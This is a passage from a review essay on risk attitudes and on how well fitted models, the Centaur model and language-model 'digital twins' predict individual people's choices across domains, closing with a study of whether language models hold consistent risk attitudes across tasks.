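The paper that introduced the DOSPERT questionnaire also proposed a way to tell the two apart. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, assume that people weigh what they expect to gain from an activity against how risky it seems to them:

willingness = a × expected benefit − b × perceived risk + constant

Here a is how much a person cares about the benefit, and b is how much they mind the risk as they see it. A person with a negative b would be drawn to risk.

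To estimate these numbers, the researchers gave students at Ohio State University an early version of the questionnaire, with ten activities in each of five domains. The students rated each activity from 1 to 5 on its risk, its benefit and how likely they were to do it. The researchers then fitted the equation separately to each student's answers in each domain. For recreational activities, the average values were 0.38 for a, 0.16 for b and 2.31 for the constant.

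Suppose a climber and a novice both have these average values and look at the same cliff. The climber rates the benefit of climbing it at 5 and the risk at 2, while the novice rates the benefit at 2 and the risk at 5.

- Climber: 0.38 × 5 − 0.16 × 2 + 2.31 = 3.89
- Novice: 0.38 × 2 − 0.16 × 5 + 2.31 = 2.27

The climber will probably go up and the novice probably won't, although they mind risk equally. About 70 percent of the gap in their willingness comes from the difference in the benefit they expect. If a guide persuaded the novice that the cliff was as safe as the climber thinks it is, the novice's willingness would rise only to 2.75.

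Someone watching from the ground might mistake an experienced climber for a risk-taker. People may make the same mistake about entrepreneurs. Weber and colleagues cite research in which entrepreneurs, unlike other managers, were too optimistic about the risks but didn't like risk any more than those managers did.

### How much the domain still matters

Weber and colleagues conclude that people look bold in one domain and careful in another mainly because they see the risks and benefits differently. Of nearly 580 fitted equations, only three showed a student clearly attracted to perceived risk.

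But their averages still differ a lot between domains. The last column of this table applies them to an activity that a student rates 3 for both benefit and risk.

| Domain | a | b | Constant | Predicted willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 0.20 | 0.28 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| Health and safety | 0.27 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 1.81 |
| Recreational | 0.38 | 0.16 | 2.31 | 2.97 |
| Ethical | 0.32 | 0.21 | 2.07 | 2.40 |
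| Social | 0.20 | 0.11 | 2.66 | 2.93 |

Even with identical ratings, willingness varies by about 1.2 points across domains on a five-point scale. In the larger group from which these students came, women's unadjusted averages ranged from 1.96 for ethical risks to 3.48 for social ones, a difference of about 1.5 points. On this rough comparison, much of the difference between domains remains after accounting for perceptions. The true remainder is probably smaller, because errors in the ratings make the estimates of a and b too low, so too much of the difference is attributed to the constant.

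The paper's evidence that attitudes are consistent is also weaker than it looks. By the ordinary measure of willingness to take risks, none of the 116 students was risk averse in all five domains and only four were risk seeking in all five. By the measure of attitude toward perceived risk (b), 99 disliked perceived risk in at least one domain and liked it in none. But the first measure compares students with one another, while the second depends only on whether b is above or below zero. By either measure, only two students were averse in one domain and seeking in another.

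For a proxy, the size of b matters as well as its sign. The estimates of b in different domains were not significantly correlated, so students who minded financial risks more than their peers did not reliably mind health risks more. Each estimate was based on only ten activities, so noise could have hidden a moderate correlation. Still, a developer who had measured Dana's b for money would have little basis for applying it to motorcycles.

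Blais and Weber (2006) followed up with a shorter questionnaire in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, and found that willingness to take risks varied about seven times as much within a person as between people. Some of the variation within a person is noise, and some reflects preferences that nearly everyone shares for certain activities over others.

The model also assumes that perceptions lead to willingness, but willingness could instead shape perceptions. In the 2002 study, students who expected more benefit from an activity also tended to rate it as less risky (average correlation −0.46), although in reality riskier activities often bring greater benefits. Someone may underrate the danger of climbing because they love it. If so, accident statistics would do little to change their mind.

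### Stable habits and inaccurate beliefs

A person can take the same risks year after year without understanding them. In *The Relevance of Subjective Benefits in Risky Choice Across ten Domains*, Jarecki and Wilke had 226 people play a game with risky choices from ten areas of life, and tested them again later. People's willingness to take risks was very stable within each domain, but their beliefs about the risks and returns did not match the real order in statistical databases.

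The benefits people expected influenced the risks they took, as the risk-return model predicts. Prospect theory's risk-attitude parameters were mostly unrelated to what people did in the game. A proxy that predicts Dana well in a familiar domain may therefore have learned the effects of her mistaken beliefs, and it would keep making the same mistakes for her.

### Betting on what you know

Knowledge can also affect choices without changing how likely people think success is. Under expected utility theory, someone who gives a football team a 70 percent chance of winning should be equally happy to bet on the team or on a lottery with a 70 percent chance. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found that people prefer to bet on their own judgment when they feel knowledgeable, and on the lottery when they don't. They call this the competence hypothesis.

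In one experiment, researchers asked 110 psychology students how much they knew about politics and football, then recruited 23 who felt strong in one and weak in the other. Each student predicted the winners of 20 football games and of 20 states in the 1988 presidential election, and estimated the chance that each prediction was right. The researchers then offered each student sets of three bets that were equally likely to win by the student's own estimate: one on a prediction in the strong subject, one on a prediction in the weak subject and one on drawing a numbered chip from a box.

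| Bet | Ranked first | Would have won |
|---|---|---|
| Strong subject | 56% | 60% |
| Weak subject | 23% | 64% |
| Chip from a box | 21% | 69% |

The students did worst on the bets they liked most, because they were most overconfident about the subject they knew best. They counted as experts based on their own ratings of their knowledge, so the experiment tested the effect of feeling competent.

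If students had misstated their chances, the bets wouldn't have been equal in their own minds. Another experiment avoided this problem by never asking for a probability. Sixty-eight students priced bets that paid $15 if a statement was true. Some priced a bet that New York is more than 2,500 miles from San Francisco, and others a bet that it is less. Since one side or the other has to win, prices based on expected value should average $7.50 across the two sides, whatever people believe about the distance. The average was $7.12 for familiar subjects, nearly 20 percent more than the $5.96 for unfamiliar ones, such as the distance from Beijing to Bangkok.

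This is a problem for anyone who infers beliefs from bets. For a question about student housing at Stanford, where the participants studied, the median prices for the two sides of the bet were $7.50 and $10. Dividing each price by the $15 prize gives implied probabilities that add up to 117 percent. For the same kind of question about a university in Las Vegas, the median prices were $3 and $7, and the implied probabilities add up to 67 percent.

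Heath and Tversky argue that people bet for credit as well as money. A football fan can take credit for a winning bet and blame a losing one on an upset. Someone who knows nothing about football gets little credit for a lucky guess and looks ignorant after a wrong one.

Later experiments suggest that the situation also has to remind people of what they don't know. In *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) found that people avoided bets with vague odds when they could compare them with clearer bets, but this aversion seemed to disappear when they judged a vague bet on its own. Comparison with better-informed people can also make people avoid vague bets. In three experiments, Moore and colleagues (2010) found that feeling competent and disliking vague odds affect choices independently. People still preferred clear odds to a bet on their own ability when the vagueness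 came from chance and not from doubts about that ability.

### Doctors, patients and students

Changes in wording affected experienced physicians at least as much as patients in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, the surgery experiment that Dana's example resembles. If experts had firmer views about how to weigh outcomes, the wording should have affected them less. The experiment included 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18 percent of respondents preferred radiation to surgery when the figures counted survivors, and 44 percent when they counted deaths.

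In *Numbers do not add up!*, Macchi and Zulato (2021) repeated the experiment in Milan with 50 medical students, 50 statistics students and 50 students of other subjects. Overall, 81 percent chose surgery with the survival wording and 20 percent with the mortality wording. The wording had a large effect in all three groups. The effect was largest among the statistics students, but groups of 50 are too small to rank reliably.

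However, many participants had misread the figures. The mortality wording gives 10 deaths during surgery, 32 by the end of year one and 66 by the end of year five. Each number includes the ones before it, but some people added them up and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. Macchi and Zulato therefore ran a version that gave 10 deaths, then 22 more, then 34 more. Here, 71 percent of people chose surgery with the mortality wording and 73 percent with the survival wording. About 45 people read each description, so the study could have missed a modest framing effect. In a further study of 430 people, 52 percent of those who read the original mortality figures thought the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11 percent for two clearer versions.

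The physicians in the 1982 experiment may have made the same mistake. If so, their answers show that medical knowledge didn't keep them from misreading a confusing sentence, and are weaker evidence of how firmly they held their trade-off between survival and the risks of surgery.

Teaching people statistics may reduce framing effects. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* reports that lessons in probability and sampling partly reduced several of these effects among medical students and young doctors in Argentina. Attribute framing, the kind closest to Dana's surgery question, was among the hardest to reduce. Participants answered the same questionnaire before and after the lessons, so some may have improved because they remembered it.

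In some tasks, experts hardly differ from anyone else. *Physician Behavior under Prospective Payment Schemes* describes an experiment in which doctors and students behaved almost alike when deciding how many services to provide to patients under different payment rules. The only significant difference was that students, when paid a fee for each service, provided too many services to one type of patient, while doctors provided the best number. Researchers usually tell all participants in such experiments how the services affect the patient, which removes much of the advantage of knowing medicine.

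The setting can matter more to experts than to other people. In *Which patients do I treat?*, physicians and economists allocated resources in a task described in either medical or neutral economic terms. The researchers measured how far each group's choices were from three simple rules. The physicians' choices were closer to the rule of helping as many people as possible when the description was medical (an average distance of 462) than when it was neutral (552). The economists showed the opposite pattern (502 medical, 399 neutral). Professional norms seem to have made both groups' choices more regular in a familiar setting. A proxy fitted to a physician's medical choices would look more accurate than it would be in other settings.

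Hill, Kusev and van Schaik (2019), in *Choice Under Risk*, found an even larger difference between occupations. They gave 32 choices modelled on the disease problem to 60 people in safety-critical jobs, such as police officers and ambulance workers, and 60 in white-collar jobs, such as bankers and sales executives. The safety workers showed the usual framing effect, and the white-collar workers showed the reverse. The reversal contradicts most research on framing, and a marketing company recruited the sample, so the study needs repeating with more people. Even if the difference is real, the jobs may not have caused it, because people choose jobs partly to suit their attitudes.

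### Dealers and professional traders

The best evidence that practice can remove an inconsistency comes from experienced traders. In 2003, the economist John List reported an experiment with 148 people at a sports card show, half of them dealers. Each received one of two collectibles at random and could swap it for the other. If owning an item made no difference, about half should have swapped. About 45 percent of the dealers did, compared with 23 percent of the other visitors.

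People who don't mind giving things up may be more likely to become dealers, so the comparison can't show that experience made the difference. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2011) addressed this by giving people market experience in an experiment, and found that experience alone could eliminate the anomaly.

Dealers may have learned only to be less wary of trading. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguish uncertainty about which item one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, such as the fear of a bad deal. They required one group to give up their items in a series of practice trades and let another group choose whether to trade. Afterwards, only the group that had been given a choice was still reluctant to trade. On this evidence, people can lose the reluctance without learning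 anything new about what the items are worth. The effect might carry over to other kinds of trading, but there is no reason to expect it to make a card dealer's choices about surgery unusually consistent.

Experience doesn't protect professional traders from another inconsistency, myopic loss aversion, which is a tendency to avoid good long-term gambles because one looks at the results too often and dwells on each loss. Suppose a $1 bet has a one-third chance of winning $2.50 and a two-thirds chance of losing the dollar, and a person weighs losses one and a half times as much as gains. One bet is worth ⅓ × 2.50 − 1.5 × ⅔ × 1, or about −$0.17, so the person refuses it. Three bets taken together lose money only if all three lose, which has a chance of 8 in 27. The set is worth about $0.06, so the same person accepts it.

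Haigh and List used this gamble in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (2005), with 54 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students. Participants could bet up to 100 units per round. Some bet and saw the results one round at a time, and others three rounds at a time. Students bet about 51 units per round when the rounds were separate and 62 when they were grouped, while traders bet about 45 and 75. Grouping the rounds therefore raised the traders' bets by more than twice as much as the students'.

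The effect also appears in traders' ordinary work. Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016) varied how often professional traders received price information, and those who received it less often invested about a third more in risky assets. A trader's caution on a given day could depend partly on how often the screen updates, and a proxy trained on the trades alone would lack that information.

### Philosophers and moral dilemmas

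Moral philosophers spend years thinking about cases like the sacrificial dilemmas, but the way a case is presented can still affect philosophers' answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, compared professional philosophers with other academics. They varied the order in which people read several versions of a dilemma and the wording of the disease problem. Both affected the philosophers' answers substantially, and at least as much as they affected the other academics'.

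Asking people to wait and consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or that they had a stable opinion, were no less susceptible to them.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) later tested ethicists and laypeople for five biases. The ethicists were slightly less biased in some cases but still showed some of the biases. Philosophers may know more arguments about a dilemma than Dana does, but they rarely find out whether they answered it correctly, whereas a card dealer quickly learns what a bad trade costs.

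### Copying an expert

Suppose a developer fits a proxy to the climber's record of climbs and then asks it about a diving trip. The climber has never dived and rates the benefit at 3 and the risk at 4. With the same a, b and constant, the climber's willingness to dive is 0.38 × 3 − 0.16 × 4 + 2.31, or 2.81. A proxy that had learned only the climber's willingness to climb would apply the same 3.89 to diving and book the trip.

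To avoid this, the developer could record what the climber believes about each cliff as well as whether they climb it, and then ask what they believe about diving, since even detailed data about cliffs wouldn't reveal that. The same applies to other specialists, including the military medics whose decisions developers have tried to copy. For a decision in another domain, such as a pension, the developer would also need to re-estimate a, b and the constant.

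Experts may also become more cautious when they know they lack expertise, as the competence effect suggests. Records of choices within their field contain few examples of this caution, so a proxy based on them could apply an expert's confidence to subjects where the expert would have none. To prevent this, the developer would have to include some choices about subjects the expert doesn't know well.

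A proxy that uses accident statistics or medical data in place of the missing beliefs might make better decisions, but not necessarily the ones the expert would make. If the climber greatly overestimates the danger of diving, a proxy with the correct figures might book a trip that the climber would refuse. The developer could show the climber the figures first and see whether the answer changes.

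## Models and digital twins tested on choices they were not fitted to

To find out whether a proxy fitted to choices about cliffs can decide about diving, a developer has to test it on choices that were not used to fit it. Economists have tested models of people in general this way, and psychologists and marketing researchers have tested models of individuals. The results depend heavily on how much the new choices differ from the old ones.

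### Three measures of transfer

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) sets out three ways to measure how well a fitted model works on a new group of people. Suppose an economist fits prospect theory to the certainty equivalents of students in Zurich, then uses it to predict those of farmers in Kenya. The first measure is the typical error of those predictions, say $6. The second compares that error with the error if the theory had been fitted to the farmers' own answers, say $5. The third compares it with the lowest error that any of several rival methods would have achieved, say $4.

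- The transfer error is the error in the new group, $6.
- The normalised transfer error divides this by the smallest error that any of the methods achieves when fitted to the new group, so it is 6 / 4 = 1.5. This allows for the fact that some groups are harder to predict than others.
- The transfer deterioration divides it by the same theory's error when fitted to the new group, so it is 6 / 5 = 1.2. A high figure means that data from the new group would help a lot.

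A model can have low transfer deterioration and still predict poorly. A theory whose predictions missed by $20 whether or not the economist refitted it would get a perfect score of 1.

Andrews and colleagues applied these measures to 44 groups of people from 14 earlier papers, all of whom had stated certainty equivalents for gambles with two possible prizes. The researchers compared expected utility and prospect theory with two machine-learning methods. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the gambles into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize is above $50, and predicts the same value for every gamble in a group.

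When the researchers fitted and tested the methods on the same group, both machine-learning methods beat both economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's errors were only 6 percent larger than the forest's, while expected utility's were 21 percent larger.

The order changed when Andrews and colleagues fitted each method to one group and tested it on another. With the best and worst 5 percent of pairs left out, the normalised transfer error ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the forest. They prove that a range built this way has at least an 81 percent chance of containing the result for a new group, if that group comes from the same source as the old ones. Both methods sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but the forest did much worse when it failed. The gap narrowed when they fitted the methods to three groups at once.

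### New lotteries are harder than new people

Thirty of the 44 groups came from a single study that used the same 27 lotteries in almost every country. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at those 30, the ranges for transfer error were practically the same for every method. The forest predicted the choices of new people as well as prospect theory did, so its difficulty with transfer must have come mostly from new lotteries rather than from its flexibility in fitting the quirks of each group.

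They explain this with a small example. One group says a coin flip for $10 or nothing is worth $3. An economist fits expected utility to that answer, and a programmer fits a decision tree, which learns to predict $3. A second group says the same flip is worth $4, so both models are wrong by $1. A third group values a gamble that pays $20 with a 10 percent chance and $10 otherwise, and says it is worth $11. Expected utility predicts a little under $11, but the tree still predicts $3, even though the gamble pays at least $10.

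The real data fit this explanation. The researchers used only the lotteries each group had faced, not the answers, to predict how much worse the forest would do than prospect theory, and their predictions were fairly accurate. In three groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the forest was trained on one of those groups, its errors elsewhere averaged about 5.5 times those of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times when it was trained on one of the other groups.

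A developer who has only Dana's insurance records is in much the same position, because the records cover a narrow range of losses and probabilities. A theory with a few adjustable numbers is probably a safer choice than a flexible program. But the gambles tested were all for money with stated odds, and the models predicted a group's answers, not any one person's. The Alcoa employees' insurance and investment choices suggest that even a good theory can fail on a different kind of choice.

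Newer work has narrowed the gap between theories and machine learning but has not tested transfer as strictly. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used a computer search to find formulas that predict people's choices in 8,931 problems, each with about 50 human answers. The search rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory, and its version of prospect theory was about as accurate as one built from a neural network (82.4 and 82.33 percent). Both figures come from one dataset, so we can't tell from them which version would do better on unfamiliar lotteries.

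*How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) applies one set of eight simple decision rules to three datasets with different people, problems and designs, and reports the same broad pattern in all three. Repeating an analysis is an easier test than making a prediction in advance. Researchers had also chosen the problems in one dataset to provoke well-known anomalies, which brought people's choices closer to the rules, so the choice of problems affected how good the model looked, as it did with the forest.

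### Centaur

Centaur is a much broader attempt to predict people in general. Its developers fine-tuned Llama, an openly available language model, on text records of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They report that it can predict the choices of new participants, as well as choices in familiar tasks with a new cover story and in some tasks from new domains. A critique also titled *Centaur* accepts that the model beat existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

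Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, told The New York Times (2025) that prediction is "a red herring" in Centaur's case, because its developers used no theory of how the mind works. Marcel Binz, one of the developers, agreed that Centaur doesn't yet offer such a theory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, and would probably fit any data with regular patterns. This could matter even to a developer who only wants good predictions, because it's hard to tell in advance which new choices a model will get wrong if nobody knows why its predictions are right.

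Other critics suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the text Centaur received on the four tasks where it had done best. One version removed the instructions, another replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, and a third kept only the person's sequence of earlier responses. Centaur still predicted people better than specialised cognitive models did on all four tasks in the first two versions, and on two of the four in the third. Liu and Ding conclude that it uses statistical cues, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate answers.

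The version with only the responses is the most convincing, because Centaur could not have known what the task was. The false order to answer "J" every time is weaker evidence, because the text still showed a person who was plainly not following it, so ignoring the order was a sensible way to predict that person's next response. Centaur also did best with the original text in every comparison, so it made some use of the instructions.

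These cues come from watching a person partway through a task. A proxy making Dana's first decision in a new situation doesn't have them, and neither does a program generating a whole session of choices by itself. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) evaluated Centaur as a synthetic participant and don't think it is ready for that role.

In at least one task, Centaur's simulated players look realistic as a group. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes a decision game in which some people plan ahead, others repeat whatever was rewarded last time, and many do a bit of both. The simulated players split in much the same way. That would be useful for planning an experiment, but it doesn't show which kind of player Dana is.

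### Twins of individuals

A digital twin is a language model that is given one person's past answers and predicts that person's other answers. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built a public dataset for this purpose by surveying 2,058 Americans in four rounds, which took each person nearly two and a half hours in total. The twins received people's answers about their background, personality, mental abilities and economic preferences, including risk aversion and loss aversion. They then predicted answers to 88 other questions from 16 classic experiments on judgement and decision-making and a survey about buying 40 products. People answered the same 88 questions again in the last round, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

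Accuracy here measures how close two answers are, from 0 for the largest possible miss to 1 for an exact match. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. On yes-or-no questions, only a match counts. The twins scored 71.72 percent, and people's own second answers scored 81.72 percent. The researchers report the twins' accuracy as 87.67 percent of people's retest accuracy.

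Random guessing would have scored 59.17 percent, so the twins' accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. They closed only a little over half of the gap between guessing and people's consistency with their own earlier answers. Retest accuracy isn't a strict upper limit, since a twin that always gave a person's usual answer could beat it, as with the kidney questions. Toubia and colleagues tried about a dozen other versions, with different models, formats and instructions, and all of them scored between 67 and 72 percent.

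Random guessing is also too weak a baseline, because a language model given no information about Dana can still predict roughly how Americans answer surveys. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore compared full twins with twins built from less information. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes in total, on subjects such as privacy, politics, hiring and luxury goods. The correlations in the table show how well the twins reproduced differences between people on each outcome.

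| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins missed by 25.2 percent of the scale on average, and the model that knew nothing about the person missed by 26.6 percent. So more than 500 answers made the typical miss about 5 percent smaller. Compared with the 14 demographic details, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. (The correlation for the model that knew nothing isn't zero because people sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

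A correlation of 0.197 means that if Amir's twin gives a higher answer than Dana's twin, there is about a 56 percent chance that Amir's own answer is higher than Dana's. Noise in people's answers can't explain much of why the correlation is so low. If the new questions were as reliable as a typical question about willingness to take risks, correcting for their noise would raise the correlation only to about 0.25.

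### How a twin can be accurate and know little about the person

Suppose three people rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how willing they are to try a new investment, and two developers build digital twins of them.

| | Person's answer | First developer's twin | Second developer's twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Dana | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Carlos | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Accuracy | | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The first developer's twins all give the same answer, so they don't show how the three people differ. They score 0.89 because most people are near the middle, and they get Dana's level exactly right only because she is average. The second developer's twins would be better for ranking people. They put everyone in the right order, with a correlation of 1, but score only 0.67 because each is two points too high.

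Peng and colleagues found a similar real case in a question about feeling a lack of control. Adding the full personal data to the demographic details raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

A twin can also look well informed about a person when a study correlates the twin's answers with the person's across many questions, instead of comparing people on one question. Almost everyone agrees more strongly that children need affection than that taxes are too low. A twin that knew only this would correlate equally well with Dana's answers and Carlos's. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) calculated both kinds of correlation for the *Twin-2K-500* tasks with several newer models. Correlations across questions were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks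 they were no higher than random answers could produce. Accuracy was between 67.8 and 72.0 percent, much as before.

Answers also varied less across twins than across people in 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues measured. On average, a full twin's answers were closer to those of the model given no information about the person (17.5 percent of the scale away) than to those of the person it was meant to represent (25.2 percent).

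A narrow spread can be appropriate when a forecaster knows little about someone, because the best guess is then close to the average. If predictions correlate at 0.2 with people's real answers, the best possible ones would have only a fifth of the spread of those answers. Making the twins more varied without giving them better information would make their errors larger. The narrow spread is a problem if a company treats a thousand twins as a thousand customers, because the boldest and most cautious customers will be missing.

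Either the models use people's answers badly or the answers contain little information about the new choices, and both are probably partly true. Different measures of risk preference agree only weakly even in real people, so no program could predict one very well from another. But the full twins had hundreds of answers to combine and were still barely more accurate than the demographic ones. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the survey data, but no version achieved a correlation above 0.232. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, possibly because Centaur is based on an older model or because the researchers formatted the questions differently from its training data.

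### Risky choices in the twin studies

Some of the twins' worst failures were on the *Twin-2K-500* questions about risk. One was the Allais problem, which offers a safer and a riskier gamble in two versions. Under expected utility theory, a person should choose the same way in both, but many people don't. The human participants were divided, and their choices differed between the versions. Every twin chose the safer gamble, even though the twins had been given each person's answers to questions about risk aversion.

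Another question described a flu that kills 10 percent of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5 percent of those who take it. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of the twins. Zhang and Ma found refusal rates between 0.2 and 9.4 percent in twins built on five other models. A developer who used such a twin to make medical decisions for Dana would have almost no chance of learning that she would refuse.

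The digital twins of Toubia and colleagues showed the usual framing effect in the disease problem and set higher selling prices than buying prices. But when Zhang and Ma gave the same personal data to three DeepSeek models, none showed the framing effect. Whether a twin responds to wording therefore seems to depend on the underlying model.

Language models have probably been trained on many descriptions of famous experiments, so a twin that reproduces one may be repeating the published result. This makes the disease problem, which is more than 40 years old, a poor test. When Peng and colleagues tested whether twins tend to stick with a default option, as people do, the twins showed a strong effect in a well-known version of the experiment and none in a new version.

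Zhang and Ma also tested whether twins adjust to changed circumstances, using surveys from different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave the models either the date or a description of the state of the pandemic and recent events. The models usually recognised the information, but it made little difference to how well they predicted people's answers. One model's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whichever information it received.

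### New questions from the same survey

The most encouraging results come from *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), which used a German household survey that has run since 1984 and was not designed for building twins. For each of 500 people, the researchers set aside 183 questions and gave the models up to 766 other answers. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent, and the best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the correlation Peng and colleagues found.

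Personal data also made a much bigger difference. In one set of tests, a model given no information about the person scored about 65 percent. Demographic details raised the score to 70.6 percent, and the person's full set of answers raised it to 76.2 percent. Most of the improvement came before the last quarter of the answers was added. Asking the model to reason before answering improved correlations but not accuracy.

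The twins had an easier task, however. Kinzinger and Hartmann drew the 183 questions at random from the same round of the same survey, so the models' input usually included answers on closely related topics. More than half covered work, housing or migration, and only about seven covered attitudes, values and personality. A model given the fact that Dana rents her flat can probably infer that she isn't paying off a mortgage on it. The researchers removed near-duplicate questions, but facts about a person's life are connected in ways that attitudes to risk often aren't. The study is good evidence that twins can fill gaps in a survey, but it didn't test whether they can predict a later year or a different kind of decision.

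Two other studies that Kinzinger and Hartmann describe suggest that choices in experiments are harder to predict. Park and colleagues built digital twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The twins reached 83 percent of people's own retest accuracy on a survey of social attitudes and 80 percent on a personality questionnaire, but only 66 percent on economic games. In a follow-up to Centaur that covered more experiments, giving a chat model a description of a person didn't improve its predictions of their behaviour.

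### New people and new products

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, asked whether a twin would do better with less but more relevant information. They used the *Twin-2K-500* questions about whether people would buy a product at a given price. A program searched for earlier survey answers that helped predict 20 people's decisions about 20 products. It chose two characteristics, how much people restrain their spending and how much they like distinctive brands, and measured them with only seven survey questions. It also wrote rules for when each characteristic should matter.

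The researchers then stopped changing the rules and tested them on 30 other people and 20 other products. People had answered the purchase questions twice, and the rules raised accuracy from 0.573 to 0.623 on the first set of answers and from 0.558 to 0.626 on the second. Larger models that read the full survey did not clearly beat the small model that was given seven answers. So the original twins had either not used useful information or lost it among hundreds of other answers.

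The improved twins still scored far below people's own consistency of 0.850, and a coin flip would score 0.5. Deng and colleagues claim only that their method transfers to new people and products within this one task. In a new context, the method needs some people's decisions to identify which characteristics matter there. To use it for Dana's pension, a developer would need other people's pension choices, but not her own past ones.

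### From everyday writing to a questionnaire

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people instead of survey answers, and asked the models to fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. They compared the results with those of models given no posts, and with scores drawn at random from a large earlier sample of internet users.

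The posts helped in some cases but not others. For openness to experience, which the questionnaire scores from 1 to 5, GPT-4's estimates were off by an average of 0.58 without the posts and 0.50 with them. Random scores were off by 0.68. Gemma, a much smaller model, was off by 0.47 without seeing any posts, so a low average error did not show that a model had learned anything about the person.

The errors also differed greatly between people, which the average does not show. When given the posts, GPT-4 missed by about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the group and by about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Half of the whole group scored above 4.25, so a model that rated nearly everyone as very open would produce errors like these. Giving the models more of a person's writing did not steadily reduce their errors.

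GPT-4 was better at acting out a personality profile than at inferring one from posts. When the researchers gave it a person's real personality scores, it turned them into fairly consistent questionnaire answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. GPT-4 is several years old and the other three models were small, so current models may infer more from the same posts.

If Dana is close to average, a developer loses little by using a twin that defaults to typical answers, or even by using no twin. Her personal data would be most valuable if she were unusually bold or cautious, but these models were least accurate for people with extreme scores.

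## Whether language models keep their own risk attitudes and trade-offs

A proxy can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the person's data. Suppose Dana is about equally cautious with her pension and her health, and a developer finds a language model that makes the same pension choices as she does. If the model turns out to be much bolder about health, the match breaks down even though Dana hasn't changed. A match carries over only if the person and the system both behave predictably in the new context. (Both could change and still match, but only if they changed in the same direction and by about the same amount.)

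### Six models in three tasks

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models and 100 people on three simulated tasks. In the first, both the models and the people steered a drone across a grid in an unpredictable wind. In the second, they watched a patient's vital signs and chose a triage level from 1 (immediate treatment) to 5 (non-urgent). In the third, they divided money between assets of low, medium and high volatility.

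A system that gives a very sick patient a low priority may have missed the symptoms, or it may have rated the danger as high and still chosen a low priority. To distinguish these cases, the researchers also collected a danger rating from 0 to 100 in every trial. They sorted decisions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest), and fitted a curve showing the expected decision at each level of perceived danger. They used the curve's average height as the measure of the system's risk attitude.

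The slope of the curve shows how strongly decisions respond to danger. One system's choices might fall steadily from 5 when it detects no danger to 1 at maximum danger, while another chooses 3 every time. Both have a risk attitude of 3, but at a danger rating of 90 the first would choose about 1.4 and the second 3.

The table ranks the models by risk attitude in each task, with 1 as the most cautious.

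| Model | Triage | Investment | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Five of the six models stayed in the same order in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in triage and investment, so the rankings for those two tasks are identical. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), is about 0.62 for all six models, based on the ranks in the table, and 1.00 without Grok 4.

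The models ranked differently from task to task in how sharply they reacted to danger. A developer who knew how cautious a model was in one task would still have to measure this sensitivity in the next.

### What six models can show

Leaving out a model because it doesn't fit makes the agreement look better than it is, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. If the three rankings were random, the probability that five of the six models would appear in the same order in all three would be below 1 in 2,000.

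It's harder to say how common models like Grok 4 are. If these six were a random sample, one exception in six would be consistent with a true share of such models anywhere from under 1 percent to 64 percent.

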